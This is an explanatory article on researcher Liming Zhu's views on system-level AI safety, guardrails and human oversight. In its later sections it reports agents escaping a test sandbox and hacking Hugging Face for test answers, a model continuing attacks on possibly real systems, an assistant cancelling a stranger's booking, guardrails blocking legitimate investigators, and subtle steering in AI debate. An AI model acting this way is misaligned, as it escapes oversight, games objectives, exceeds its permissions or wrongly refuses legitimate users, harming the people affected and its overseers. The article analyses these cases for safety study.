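# Liming Zhu's public commentary on AI safety

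## Who Liming Zhu is and where he has spoken about AI safety

Liming Zhu is a software engineering researcher who works on how to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) safely. He is a research director at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, and a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). In 2025 and 2026 he headed Data61, CSIRO's digital and AI arm. He also represents Australia on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks. In talks and articles since 2023, he has argued that safety cannot depend on any one AI model becoming perfectly trustworthy, and that engineers must therefore also build safety into everything around the model.

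### From software architecture to AI

Zhu came to AI from software architecture, which deals with what the main parts of a program are, what each may do and how they connect. He held technical lead jobs in the software industry before taking a doctorate at UNSW, according to the biography in *Keynotes* (2023), a page from CHASE, a software engineering conference in Melbourne. His CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Liming Zhu*, dates the doctorate to 2007 and lists him from 2006 at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a computing research centre where he later led a research group.

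Some of his earlier work was on a "reference architecture" for digital data exchange in Australia's lending industry. A reference architecture is a reusable template that shows which components a certain kind of system needs and how to join them. In 2024 Zhu and four colleagues published one for systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The magazine *IEEE Software* chose the paper as the best of its year. In both cases he was working out how to arrange the parts of a system so that the whole behaves acceptably.

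That outlook predates ChatGPT. In March 2022, about eight months before its release, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) complained in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* that most AI researchers were looking for algorithmic solutions, while the problems ran through every component of an AI system and every stage of its engineering. The paper has five authors, with Qinghua Lu listed first, so it is evidence of a view Zhu shared with a group at Data61 rather than one he reached alone.

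Data61 grew out of a cut to NICTA's funding. The Australian government announced in May 2014 that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016, and in August 2015 NICTA and CSIRO confirmed a merger under the name Data61 (InnovationAUS, *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation*, 2026). Zhu moved from NICTA to Data61 and directed its research in software and computational systems from 2015 to 2025. His division covered responsible AI, cybersecurity, privacy and blockchain, and it hosted the body that set the technical standards for Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets bank customers share their data with other companies.

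Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit* reported that Jon Whittle, Data61's previous director, left on 14 November 2025 after cuts that had removed around a fifth of the staff, and that CSIRO executives told employees Zhu would become acting director. By the end of April 2026, InnovationAUS was reporting that CSIRO would merge Data61 with its manufacturing research. CSIRO (2026) confirmed in May that the combined unit would be called CSIRO Technology and that the Data61 name would gradually disappear. A conference profile last updated on 21 May 2026 still listed Zhu as director, but by 17 August CSIRO was describing him as a research director. He was therefore in charge for about nine months at most, and he gave his best-known talks before then, as one of Data61's research directors.

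Zhu argues that AI safety needs more software engineering, which is his field and his employer's business. Researchers commonly think their own discipline matters, and they are often right, but this is a reason to look at his arguments and evidence rather than rely on his titles. The same caution applies when CSIRO's staff profile credits his recent work with having "helped establish responsible AI as a system-level engineering discipline", since this is an employer's judgement of its own employee. The profile is a reasonable source for dates and posts, though it lists him as research unit director for 2025–2026 without the word "acting".

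### The international panel and the standards committees

Outsiders can more easily check his seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the report series, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one person to the panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). Panel members advise the chair on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries, under the terms in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025).

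Professor Bronwyn Fox held Australia's seat before Zhu, for the first full report in January 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). In July 2025 the UK government's list still had Australia as "awaiting nomination". Zhu appears as the Australian representative in the department's *First key update* (2025), published that October, and in its *International AI safety report 2026*.

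The seat shows that the Australian government trusted him to speak for it on the science. The report's findings are not necessarily his own opinions, because Zhu is one of 92 listed authors and the experts had collective discretion over the text. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. To learn what Zhu thinks about questions such as who should supervise AI agents, a reader has to look at what he has said under his own name.

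Zhu's own views are also hard to identify from his committee work, because committees publish text that all their members can accept, and a published standard rarely shows who argued for which clause. He contributes to the OECD's work on AI risks and accountability, and to AI standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards organisations agree on common technical rules. In Australia, he chaired the national committee on blockchain standards from 2016 to 2024. OECD.AI's profile *Liming Zhu*, from about 2023, also lists him as a member of the country's committee for AI trustworthiness and of a think tank on responsible AI at the National AI Centre. He later worked on Australia's voluntary AI safety standard.

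### Models, systems and the words for making them safe

Most of what Zhu says about safety depends on a distinction between a model and an AI system. A model is the trained component alone. In a chatbot, this is a large language model, which responds to text with text. An AI system is the model plus its software, data, tools and permissions, the people who use and monitor it, and the organisation that is responsible for it.

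Take a bank that puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer who writes that she never made a $400 payment on her card. The model composes the reply. A good deal of what decides whether the conversation can harm her, or the bank, lies outside the model:

- permissions, which might let the chatbot open a dispute but not move money or change an address
- data access, meaning the records that the software can fetch for the model, which ought to be those of the logged-in customer and nobody else
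- filters that screen what the customer types and what the model writes back, for instance to block another person's account number
- logs, so that the bank can later reconstruct what happened
- staff who can take over the conversation, reverse a transaction or switch the chatbot off

Suppose the model wrongly tells the customer that the bank has refunded her. If the chatbot cannot pay refunds, the mistake is only a false statement, which an employee can correct. If the bank has connected the same model to a payment tool with no limit, the model might pay her, or pay a thousand people who have worked out what to type. The system can also fail when the model does its job correctly. The model may accurately summarise records that faulty software has pulled from a stranger's account, causing a privacy breach that further training would not have prevented.

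Model-level safety means making the model itself behave well, by training it or by understanding its internal workings. System-level safety means designing and operating the whole system so that it prevents harm even when the model is imperfect. A sensible bank would want both. The disagreement is over how much each can be relied on, especially as models become more capable and are given more tasks.

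Three more terms come up often in this debate. *Alignment* means getting an AI to do what people intend, not only what they literally asked for or measured. The bank has an alignment problem if it scores its chatbot on the number of complaints closed and the chatbot learns to close them without resolving them. An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps to reach a goal it is given. If told to "sort out this payment", an agent might cancel the card, order a new one and write to the shop. A *guardrail* is a check or limit on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, such as the filter on account numbers or a cap on refunds. Australian policy documents also use "guardrail" to mean a practice required of an organisation, such as keeping records.

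Zhu's terms have changed over the years, so a search for "AI safety" alone will miss some of his views. In 2023 he usually spoke of "responsible AI", which in his keynote abstract on the CHASE page covers threats to humanity's existence, safety risks in critical systems and ethical risks. The same abstract describes engineers having to build "system-level quality and alignment" out of models that nobody can see into. Many AI researchers use "alignment" mainly for a property that a model gains through training, but Zhu was already applying it to whole systems. He still used the word in that wider sense in 2026, and some of his apparent disagreements with model researchers look smaller once this difference in usage is taken into account.

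### His public statements from 2023 to 2026

His most prominent talk came on Thursday 18 May 2023, when he gave a one-hour keynote, "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI", to the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Melbourne. ICSE's *Level G* (2023), the programme for the main plenary room, lists him first on the day's schedule in a hall with 1,500 seats. He was telling software engineers that responsible AI depended on their subject. The printed version, Zhu (2023), *Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI*, takes up two pages of the proceedings, far less than an hour's talk would fill. The abstract is good evidence of what he claimed and which problems he thought important, but weak evidence of how he defended the claims or what he conceded when people asked questions.

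Zhu then gave talks on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, in 2023 and 2024. SIGGRAPH Asia's *Liming Zhu* (2023) also lists a ten-minute slot for him on 14 December 2023 in the business and innovation symposium at SIGGRAPH Asia, a computer graphics conference. Slides from a talk have much the same limits as an abstract. They often have more detail, including diagrams and lists of techniques, but a bullet point may be a view the speaker endorsed, reported or meant to criticise.

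On 15 May 2024 he gave a seminar at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) on testing, transparency and accountability in AI. In the abstract in UTS's *Responsible AI Engineering* (2024), he proposed to put broad principles into practice "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models", which is one of his plainest short statements of the system-level position. By saying "necessarily", he leaves room for better models and claims only that engineers need not wait for them.

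By 2025 his subject had shifted towards who can control an AI system once it is running. He gave a keynote on "meaningful oversight" at the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction (ICMI), held on 13–17 October 2025. Multimodal systems work with several kinds of input, such as speech, images and gestures. In his abstract in ICMI's *Keynote Speakers* (2025), Zhu named particular principles for assigning responsibility as well as a general theme, which makes it more informative than most. However, the abstract predates the event and records only what he planned to argue.

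The following year he took the topic to a government audience. Terrapinn's *Liming Zhu* (2026), a speaker page from the company that organises the Technology in Government conference, lists a talk called "Designing for human oversight in the age of AI agents" and a panel on "sovereign capability", which in Australian policy means roughly the country's ability to do important things for itself. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, also had him as a speaker in 2026. ASPI's *Dr Liming Zhu* describes him as the former head of Data61. Speaker pages like these show that organisers invited him and under what title, but they give almost no insight into his reasoning, and several repeat the same biography almost word for word.

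Zhu's article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, is about AI agents that reach a goal by routes nobody intended. CSIRO republished it on 17 August 2026 as *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026). It is only a four-minute read, but Zhu wrote it alone and in continuous prose, so it shows, as the abstracts do not, which incidents he relies on, which remedy he thinks inadequate and how he gets from one to the other. When he turns to remedies, he describes what he and his colleagues at CSIRO "envisage" and mentions that they are working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on one aspect of the problem. This part describes work in progress rather than personal opinion, and the safeguards he lists are an agency's plans, not yet tested results.

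## Why he wants safety built into the whole system

Before he turned to AI agents, Zhu made his argument most broadly in a keynote to software engineers at ICSE in May 2023. In the slides, which he posted on SlideShare, he identifies three gaps in how organisations were trying to make AI responsible: ethical principles did not reach engineering practice, separate departments handled connected risks, and engineers were building on models that nobody fully understood. He thought software engineering could help close all three.

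Some of the reasoning behind the slides is in papers he wrote with CSIRO colleagues at about the same time. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo et al., 2023) covers the development of a customer-service chatbot stage by stage. One of its six authors worked at the Australian bank Westpac. Zhu, the third author, cites the paper under its other title, *Operationalising Responsible AI Using a Pattern-Oriented Approach*.

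### Principles, departments and opaque models

By 2023 governments and companies had published many lists of AI ethics principles. A developer who reads that AI should respect "human-centred values" still doesn't know what to build or how to test it. The algorithmic solutions that Zhu's group had complained about in 2022 covered only the few principles that translate into mathematics, mainly privacy and fairness. Lu and colleagues called the space between the principles and the algorithms the "principle-algorithmic gap". For example, developers can use an algorithm to even out a chatbot's error rates between groups of customers, but they still need to decide who approves a new version and when to transfer a distressed customer to a person.

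The complaint about departments came from the team's dealings with industry. Companies often had separate board committees for financial, legal and reputational risk, and managed cybersecurity and privacy separately from those. A new committee for responsible AI then competed with the others for resources. If a chatbot reveals a customer's account number, that is a privacy breach, a security failure and a legal problem at once, but each committee may see only its own part. Most organisations had too few experts to examine every AI project closely, so they relied heavily on project teams to assess themselves.

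Managers could do a good deal about both problems without new science. The opacity of models is harder to address, and Zhu's argument depends more on it. An engineer can usually read an ordinary program's code to find out why it did something. A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and in 2023 reading those numbers explained very little. If engineers cannot verify a component, they have good reason to limit the damage it can do when it fails. This reasoning is familiar from other kinds of engineering.

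### "Model Alignment != System Alignment"

One of the slides is titled "Model Alignment != System Alignment" ("!=" means "is not equal to" in programming). The title fits the example of the disputed $400 payment, where faulty software can make a good model harmful and tight permissions can keep a flawed one from doing much damage.

Experience with conventional software supports the warning about well-behaved models, because the same problem occurs there. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) recounts how the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file in July 2024 and disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. The company had validated its code months earlier and had changed only the data.

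The more hopeful claim, that a system can be acceptable even if its model is not, holds only if the checks catch the model's bad outputs or stop them from doing harm. How hard this is depends on the model. A filter that works well enough for a model that occasionally misreads a question may be useless for one that gives a tenth of customers plausible but wrong answers. Better training therefore still helps, because it leaves fewer failures for the rest of the system to handle.

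### Three directions, tried on a bank's chatbot

In the keynote, Zhu proposed that engineers put guardrails around models, pursue what he called "radical observability", and learn to understand AI systems rather than only build them. The chatbot study shows roughly what this would involve in a bank.

The chatbot runs on IBM Watson Assistant, a commercial platform, and is much simpler than ChatGPT. Employees who know the business choose the questions it should handle, write down various ways customers might ask each one, and write the answers. Machine learning matches what a customer types to one of those questions. For example, a customer who types "I don't recognise this charge" should get the bank's text about disputed payments. Because the chatbot only displays prepared answers, it may choose the wrong one but cannot make one up.

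Lu and colleagues looked for risks at six stages, from planning to monitoring, and recommended remedies from a catalogue of 63 "patterns", or reusable solutions to recurring problems. Each entry also lists the pattern's drawbacks. The patterns cover governance, the development process and the product itself.

Several of them are guardrails in the broad sense. The platform can suggest changes to its own setup, so the team recommended that a developer approve each suggestion before it reaches customers. The bank can release a new version to a small group first while keeping the old one running. The designers also have to decide when the chatbot should pass a conversation to an employee.

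In software engineering, observability is how well people can work out what is happening inside a running system from the records it produces. For the chatbot, the study recommends an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. The bank stores the chat history, possibly in a ledger that nobody can alter, and experts or auditors review all or some of it. A separate registry records which conversation design was used with which configuration. If a customer complains in June about advice she received in March, the bank can find the exchange and the version that produced it. These records can show what the chatbot did and help staff correct it, but they don't explain the model's inner workings.

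Zhu's call to understand systems is the most ambitious of the three. In the keynote's abstract, he wanted engineers to move from building functions into AI systems towards discovering and managing functions that emerge from them. Someone decided on every feature of a conventional program, but a large language model used by a bank may turn out to be able to translate, write code or offer something like legal advice, even though nobody at the bank asked for these abilities. Engineers would have to investigate such a system somewhat as a scientist would.

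The chatbot study is only a modest example of this. It recommends blind testing and k-fold cross-validation, in which a team repeatedly trains the system on most of the sample questions and tests it on the rest. These methods work well when there is a fixed list of right answers, but a chatbot that writes its own replies has no such list. The paper opens with ChatGPT, but its case study uses an earlier kind of technology. It also doesn't report how many wrong answers, complaints or harms the bank had before and after adopting the patterns. The study shows that the catalogue is useful for helping a team think of risks and possible remedies, but the paper goes further than its evidence when it claims to have demonstrated that the catalogue helps in "mitigating" those risks.

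### Where the checks sit

For systems that do generate their own answers, the clearest plan comes from Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems*, which they revised in July 2024. They put guardrails at three points:

- before the model sees a request, for instance to remove personal details or reject a question outside the system's scope
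- while the system works on the request, to check the records it fetches, the tools it calls and its intermediate steps
- after the model has answered, to check the reply before the user sees it

A "verifier", either a person or another AI, decides whether the material meets the requirements. A logging component records each part's inputs and outputs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that verification costs time and money. They suggest it for systems where accuracy and trustworthiness are critical, and automatic replies with periodic checks where speed matters more.

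To evaluate the design, the team compared it with a chatbot they had built, which used GPT-4 to answer scientists' questions about AI risks and let a human expert review and edit the answers. They found counterparts in the chatbot for the main parts of the design and concluded that the architecture was "complete and usable". This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the design can describe a system the team had already built. They did not test whether the checks caught dangerous outputs, or compare the chatbot with a version that lacked them.

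In the same paper, the authors expected foundation models to eventually absorb most of the surrounding components, which is hard to reconcile with the case for external checks. To prepare for this, they recommended small, separate components and adapters, so that engineers could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. That makes maintenance easier, but a bank still loses an independent check when its guardrail becomes part of the model it was guarding. The authors did acknowledge that continuous risk assessment might stay outside even a single very large model. Zhu's approach seems to need an external check of this kind, whatever else the model absorbs.

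### Interns, tools and frontier risks

In his talks on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, Zhu gave general audiences a simpler comparison, likening a general-purpose model to an intern rather than to a tool made for a specific job. A bank can test a forgery-detection tool on thousands of signatures that it already knows to be genuine or forged. An intern may draft letters one day and summarise contracts the next, so the employer cannot test the intern on every task in advance and relies instead on instructions, limited authority and someone who checks the work.

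This was sensible advice for businesses, particularly for the models of that time. But unlike an intern, a chatbot can repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations before anybody reads one of them, so a bank that supervised it exactly as it supervises interns would be supervising it too little.

He also spoke about frontier risks, the dangers that the most capable models may pose, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Checks against these risks can't always be left to whoever deploys the model, because a criminal deploying one won't add guardrails. Lu and colleagues propose that developers offer models through a cloud service that controls how people use them, rather than letting people run them locally without restriction. Once people can download a model and run it on their own machines, they can remove the checks around it, and any remaining safety has to come from the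 model itself or from defences elsewhere.

In his May 2024 seminar on testing, transparency and accountability, Zhu repeated the system-level argument but put more weight on measurement. The abstract published by UTS lists "measurement science" alongside design patterns and system-level understanding, which were both already part of his argument in 2023. The addition matters because measurement is needed to establish what a design pattern does.

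### What would count as evidence

Before ChatGPT appeared, Shaw and Zhu (2022) asked in *Can Software Engineering Harness the Benefits of Advanced AI?* whether software engineers could adapt their existing techniques to AI or needed new ones. The abstract doesn't say which answer either author favoured, so their separate work is a better guide to their individual views. In his keynote, Zhu called for both familiar engineering methods and a new effort to study what AI systems can do.

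Shaw, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Kang argued in *tl;dr* (2024) that software engineering had regularly absorbed new developments in AI and would do so again, though it would have to rethink what it meant by "correctness". By July 2026 Shaw was more critical of her field. She agrees with Zhu that engineers should judge the whole system in its setting, and she asks whether it is fit for its purpose rather than whether its code is perfect. But because generative AI rests on statistics, she thinks engineers can offer only probabilistic assurances about its output, and that they have no systematic way to compare the techniques for obtaining them.

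Her criticism bears on two things that system-level safety needs. One is a specification of the harm to prevent. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on making language-model systems more like other engineered products, treats a specification as a description of a system's expected behaviour, inputs and outputs. Without one, a guardrail has nothing definite to check. Some requirements are easy to write down. A simple program could test one example from the chatbot study, that every response must be available in several languages, including an Indigenous one. The study also asks assessors to look for "unethical" scenarios and responses, which no simple program can do. A bank would need people or another AI to make that judgement, and the second AI may miss the same problems as the first.

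Even precise wording can fail, as in an old case Shaw retells about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. Its instructions were to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought of the valve settings. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the software left the valve open and the reactor overheated. A guardrail that enforced the programmers' interpretation would not have prevented this, even if it had worked as designed.

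The other need is evidence that the checks work often enough. Suppose a bank requires that its chatbot reveal another customer's data in fewer than one in a million conversations, and testers find no such leak in 200,000 trials. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, or one in 67,000 here. It would need about three million trials without a leak to support its target, and customers who are trying to break the system may behave differently from the testers.

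Shaw suggests that engineers record each property of a system with its value, how credible that value is and where it came from. The bank's records would then list "one in a million" as a requirement and "below one in 67,000" as a test result, so readers could tell them apart. This approach seems to complement Zhu's plans.

False alarms matter as well. If 100 of 100,000 daily conversations are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten alerts would be false, and reviewers who learn to expect this may stop looking carefully. Adding a second filter helps much less if both miss the same cases. Zhu's group names performance among the qualities a guardrail should have, but neither the chatbot study nor the reference architecture gives the figures a bank would need to make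 this calculation.

Zhu's talks and papers are therefore more convincing about the problem than about the solution. He uses executives' remarks to illustrate the gaps he describes in the keynote, and his group's dealings with industry give some evidence that the organisational problems are real. Long practice also supports his view that engineers should look beyond the trained component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis, system specification, redundancy, rigorous verification and real-time monitoring among the basic tools for designing systems whose failure can kill people. Zhu mostly asserts that comparable methods will make systems built on opaque, general-purpose models safe enough. This may be true of a bank's chatbot with narrow permissions, where staff can reverse most mistakes, but it is harder to believe of a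 system with broad powers and no agreed list of the ways it could do harm.

Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC), reached a similar conclusion from a different field in February 2025. Human factors is the study of how people work with technology, including how accidents happen. The fifth myth in UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* is that AI technologies create the risk by themselves. Salmon argued that safety depends on people, data, organisations, procedures and other technologies, and how they all interact. His agreement makes it less likely that Zhu's position merely reflects a software engineer's preference for his own field, though Salmon was also recommending his own field's approach.

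Salmon went further than Zhu in wanting to manage interactions instead of controlling the behaviour of individual components. Zhu's guardrails are largely controls on one component, the model. Two AI systems might each pass every check on their own outputs and still do harm together, for example if a bank's chatbot and a customer's automated assistant kept reversing each other's changes to a payment. This could show up in logs that cover the whole system, so Zhu's "radical observability" fits Salmon's concern better than Zhu's guardrails do. Salmon also wrote that researchers had done little work on such interactions, so in early 2025 there was little evidence from either man's discipline about how to control them.

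## AI agents, supervision and the case for fixing the model

In 2023 Zhu mostly discussed systems that answered questions. The article CSIRO republished on 17 August 2026 is about agents, which also take actions, and by then he could base his arguments on real incidents.

Zhu begins with old stories about wishes. King Midas got exactly what he asked for and lost everything else he valued, and in *The Monkey's Paw* wishes come true in terrible ways. Zhu thinks AI agents are coming to resemble wish-granting genies, because people give them a goal and incomplete instructions and let them choose the method. He writes that researchers had foreseen this problem in theory by 1960 and that recent events have made it urgent.

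### Loopholes, rules and context

His main example is a test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could exploit software flaws. To find the most they could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that the AI hosting company Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke into its systems to get them.

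Zhu calls this an extreme case of *specification gaming*, achieving the measurable objective while defeating the task's purpose. The bank's complaint-closing chatbot does the same on a small scale. The incident also illustrates *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only because they help with something else. As Zhu points out, the models did not need to "want power" to behave this way, because access and resources were useful for finding the answers, as they would be for many other goals.

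He cites an everyday example reported by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, in which a user asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's software displayed booking limits but did not enforce them, so the agent booked further ahead than it should have. When the user asked to be moved up a waitlist, the agent cancelled someone else's reservation.

Zhu accepts that more rules against such behaviour may help, but he thinks nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. A rule also works only if the agent recognises when it applies, which Zhu illustrates with tests run by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had told its agents they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and kept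 attacking. A rule against hacking real companies would have done little to stop it, because it doubted that the companies were real.

Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, describes how investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Zhu treats the blocking as an alignment failure because it frustrated a legitimate user. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, that defenders should have such a model ready in advance, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

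These cases show that the problem exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests in which they asked models to attack things, and OpenAI had deliberately removed some protections. The gym booking is closer to ordinary use, but it is a single case.

### A supervisor without goals of its own

Zhu then asks how much judgement a developer should build into the model and how much should come from a separate supervisory system. One possible supervisor is Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a powerful AI that would pursue no goals but would estimate what is true and what a proposed action might lead to. Its appeal is that an AI without goals has less incentive to distort its answers. In Zhu's description, the supervisory AI would ask an agent to explain its plan and then have a human or another AI inspect it.

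Zhu thinks inspection is feasible because recognising a bad plan is easier than predicting one. Few people would have anticipated what the gym assistant did, but anyone who read "cancel somebody else's booking" in its plan would see the problem.

That depends on how detailed the plan is. The assistant's plan might have said only "move the user up the waitlist". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people cannot catch a mistake in the details if they approve only a high-level plan, and may miss the step that matters if they are shown hundreds. An agent may also change its plan when it meets an obstacle, so somebody would have to inspect the new plan.

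Scientist AI has unresolved problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a predictor would be safe. It also discusses the objections that a system trained only to predict might still have some implicit agency, that its predictions might affect the events they describe, and that people might struggle to get it to reveal what it knows. Zhu objects that a supervisory AI can be wrong. He writes that alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy", and applies this to the supervisor as well as the agent.

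He and his CSIRO colleagues therefore envisage combining AI supervisors with software rules, cybersecurity controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. This extends the guardrails and observability from his 2023 keynote to systems that act. He calls the approach "sociotechnical", meaning that people and organisations are part of the design. Some of these layers can limit harm even when nobody has foreseen the agent's method. For example, a gym that waited ten minutes before giving away a cancelled place could undo a bad cancellation. However, some harms can't be undone. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but the intruder had already read its data.

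### What a human overseer needs

In the abstract of his October 2025 keynote at ICMI, Zhu had already asked what makes human approval worthwhile, contrasting real influence over a system with "bureaucratic rubber-stamping". He also discussed how to decide who is responsible. Under the "lowest-cost avoider" principle, responsibility falls on those best placed to prevent the harm. "Capability-based governance" assigns it according to technical control instead of formal roles. In the gym case, both ideas suggest that responsibility lies with the gym and the assistant's developer, since the user probably could not see or close the loophole.

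*Designing Meaningful Human Oversight in AI* (2025), which Zhu wrote with four colleagues, describes the overseer's job in more detail. According to a practitioner's blog post, *AI human oversight*, the paper distinguishes an AI's "operative agency", its capacity to generate solutions, from a person's "evaluative agency", the capacity to understand, judge and if necessary replace those solutions. For example, a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis need not repeat the whole process but should be able to tell whether the reasoning makes sense.

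For this to work, people need to be able to intervene in time and to challenge decisions with reasons and evidence. Their interventions should also improve the results, so they should not simply override correct answers. Designers can help by deciding in advance when control passes to a person and by logging each handover. Under the paper's proposal, humans would still make the final judgement in fields such as legal sentencing, however accurate the AI is.

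The paper is more cautious than the August article about how easy checking is. It describes a "solve-verify asymmetry", meaning that checking an answer can take much more or much less effort than producing it. An AI might write a long report in a minute that takes a person a day to fact-check. The paper also recommends that overseers judge whether an AI's explanation is plausible to a human, because it considers tracing the model's internal computation infeasible for now. This is practical, but a plausible explanation may not give the real cause of what the model did.

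User studies give some reason to doubt that better displays will solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Supervision is also difficult because users have to pursue their own goals while judging the accuracy and safety of each step, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

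Even professionals with working monitoring may not act on a warning. In its later technical report, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Responders traced it to the cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service, and OpenAI took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI had monitoring, human responders and the power to stop the tests, and it used all three to some extent, but its staff did not realise how serious the signs were.

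### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Zhu wants to draw on different sources of evidence instead of trusting any single approach. To see why the differences matter, suppose a bank's payment agent attempts 10,000 harmful actions and the bank has three checks, each of which misses 10% of them. If the checks fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the actions, so ten get through.

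Now suppose all three checks share a blind spot that covers 5% of the harmful actions. Those 500 get through however good the checks are at everything else, so the combined miss rate is about 5%, fifty times higher. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely change this. A much cruder check that caught half the actions in the blind spot would roughly halve the number missed.

There are good reasons to expect AIs to share blind spots with the AIs they check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that many AI instances running on the same weights, the numbers that training produces, can fail in the same way. It adds that oversight is no longer an independent safeguard if AI systems help build the monitors that later oversee AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that AIs doing safety research may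 make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do. Zhu's mixture of layers is a sensible response, since a fixed cap on payments and a language model reading a plan will usually fail for different reasons.

The calculation also treats each harmful action as a single try, but a persistent agent can keep looking for a gap. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of getting past the checks, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Hundreds of blocked attempts ought to alert somebody, though. Layers are much stronger if people stop the agent after a blocked attempt, but OpenAI's experience in June suggests that this cannot be taken for granted.

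### Influence without lying

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a less obvious weakness in debate, a form of supervision in which two AIs argue over a claim before a judge who could not check it alone. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's errors, so that honest arguments win. But there may be many honest ways to win, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. In the paper's example, one debater proves that a bridge is unsafe using only true evidence, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage.

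The study is mathematical and involves no human judges or experiments on language models. The debaters go through a computation of *T* steps. At each step, one reports how likely a particular result is, and the other can challenge a report that seems too far off. Both can only estimate, so the rules tolerate small errors. This lets the first debater shift every report up or down by a small amount, Δ, depending on the hidden fact it is trying to convey.

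If the tilt is small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but the record's information about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until there is little left to reveal. The proof allows only tilts below 1/2,400, even in the most permissive case. At that size, a debate would probably need hundreds of thousands of steps to reveal much about the fact.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the challenger check for a consistent tilt over a window of *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps while a deliberate tilt persists, so the smallest tilt the check can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*. When the claim is true, a debater with a detectable tilt wins at most one time in 150, and one that doesn't tilt its reports still wins at least three times in five. The check makes more work for the judge.

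The study measures the information that reaches the judge and does not establish that anyone's beliefs change. The authors say a different version of their measure could target distortion of beliefs. They worked with the Australian AI Safety Institute, so the study is probably part of the work Zhu's August article refers to. The study exposes a weakness in the kind of supervision he proposes, because an AI could help an overseer reach the right verdict while steering what the overseer learns.

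### The case for fixing the model

Researchers who put more weight on fixing the model can accept everything Zhu says about imperfect supervisors and use it to argue against him. An agent that is good enough at finding flaws will find them in the system that contains it, as OpenAI's agents did when they exploited a previously unknown flaw. AI supervisors may share the agent's faults, and human supervisors may be slow, tired or lack the necessary expertise. External checks also tend to protect the organisation that installed them. A user's own safeguards might have noticed an unusual payment for a gym class, but might not have noticed that someone else had lost their place. An agent that understood why it shouldn't take other people's bookings would have left the reservation alone without a specific rule against taking it.

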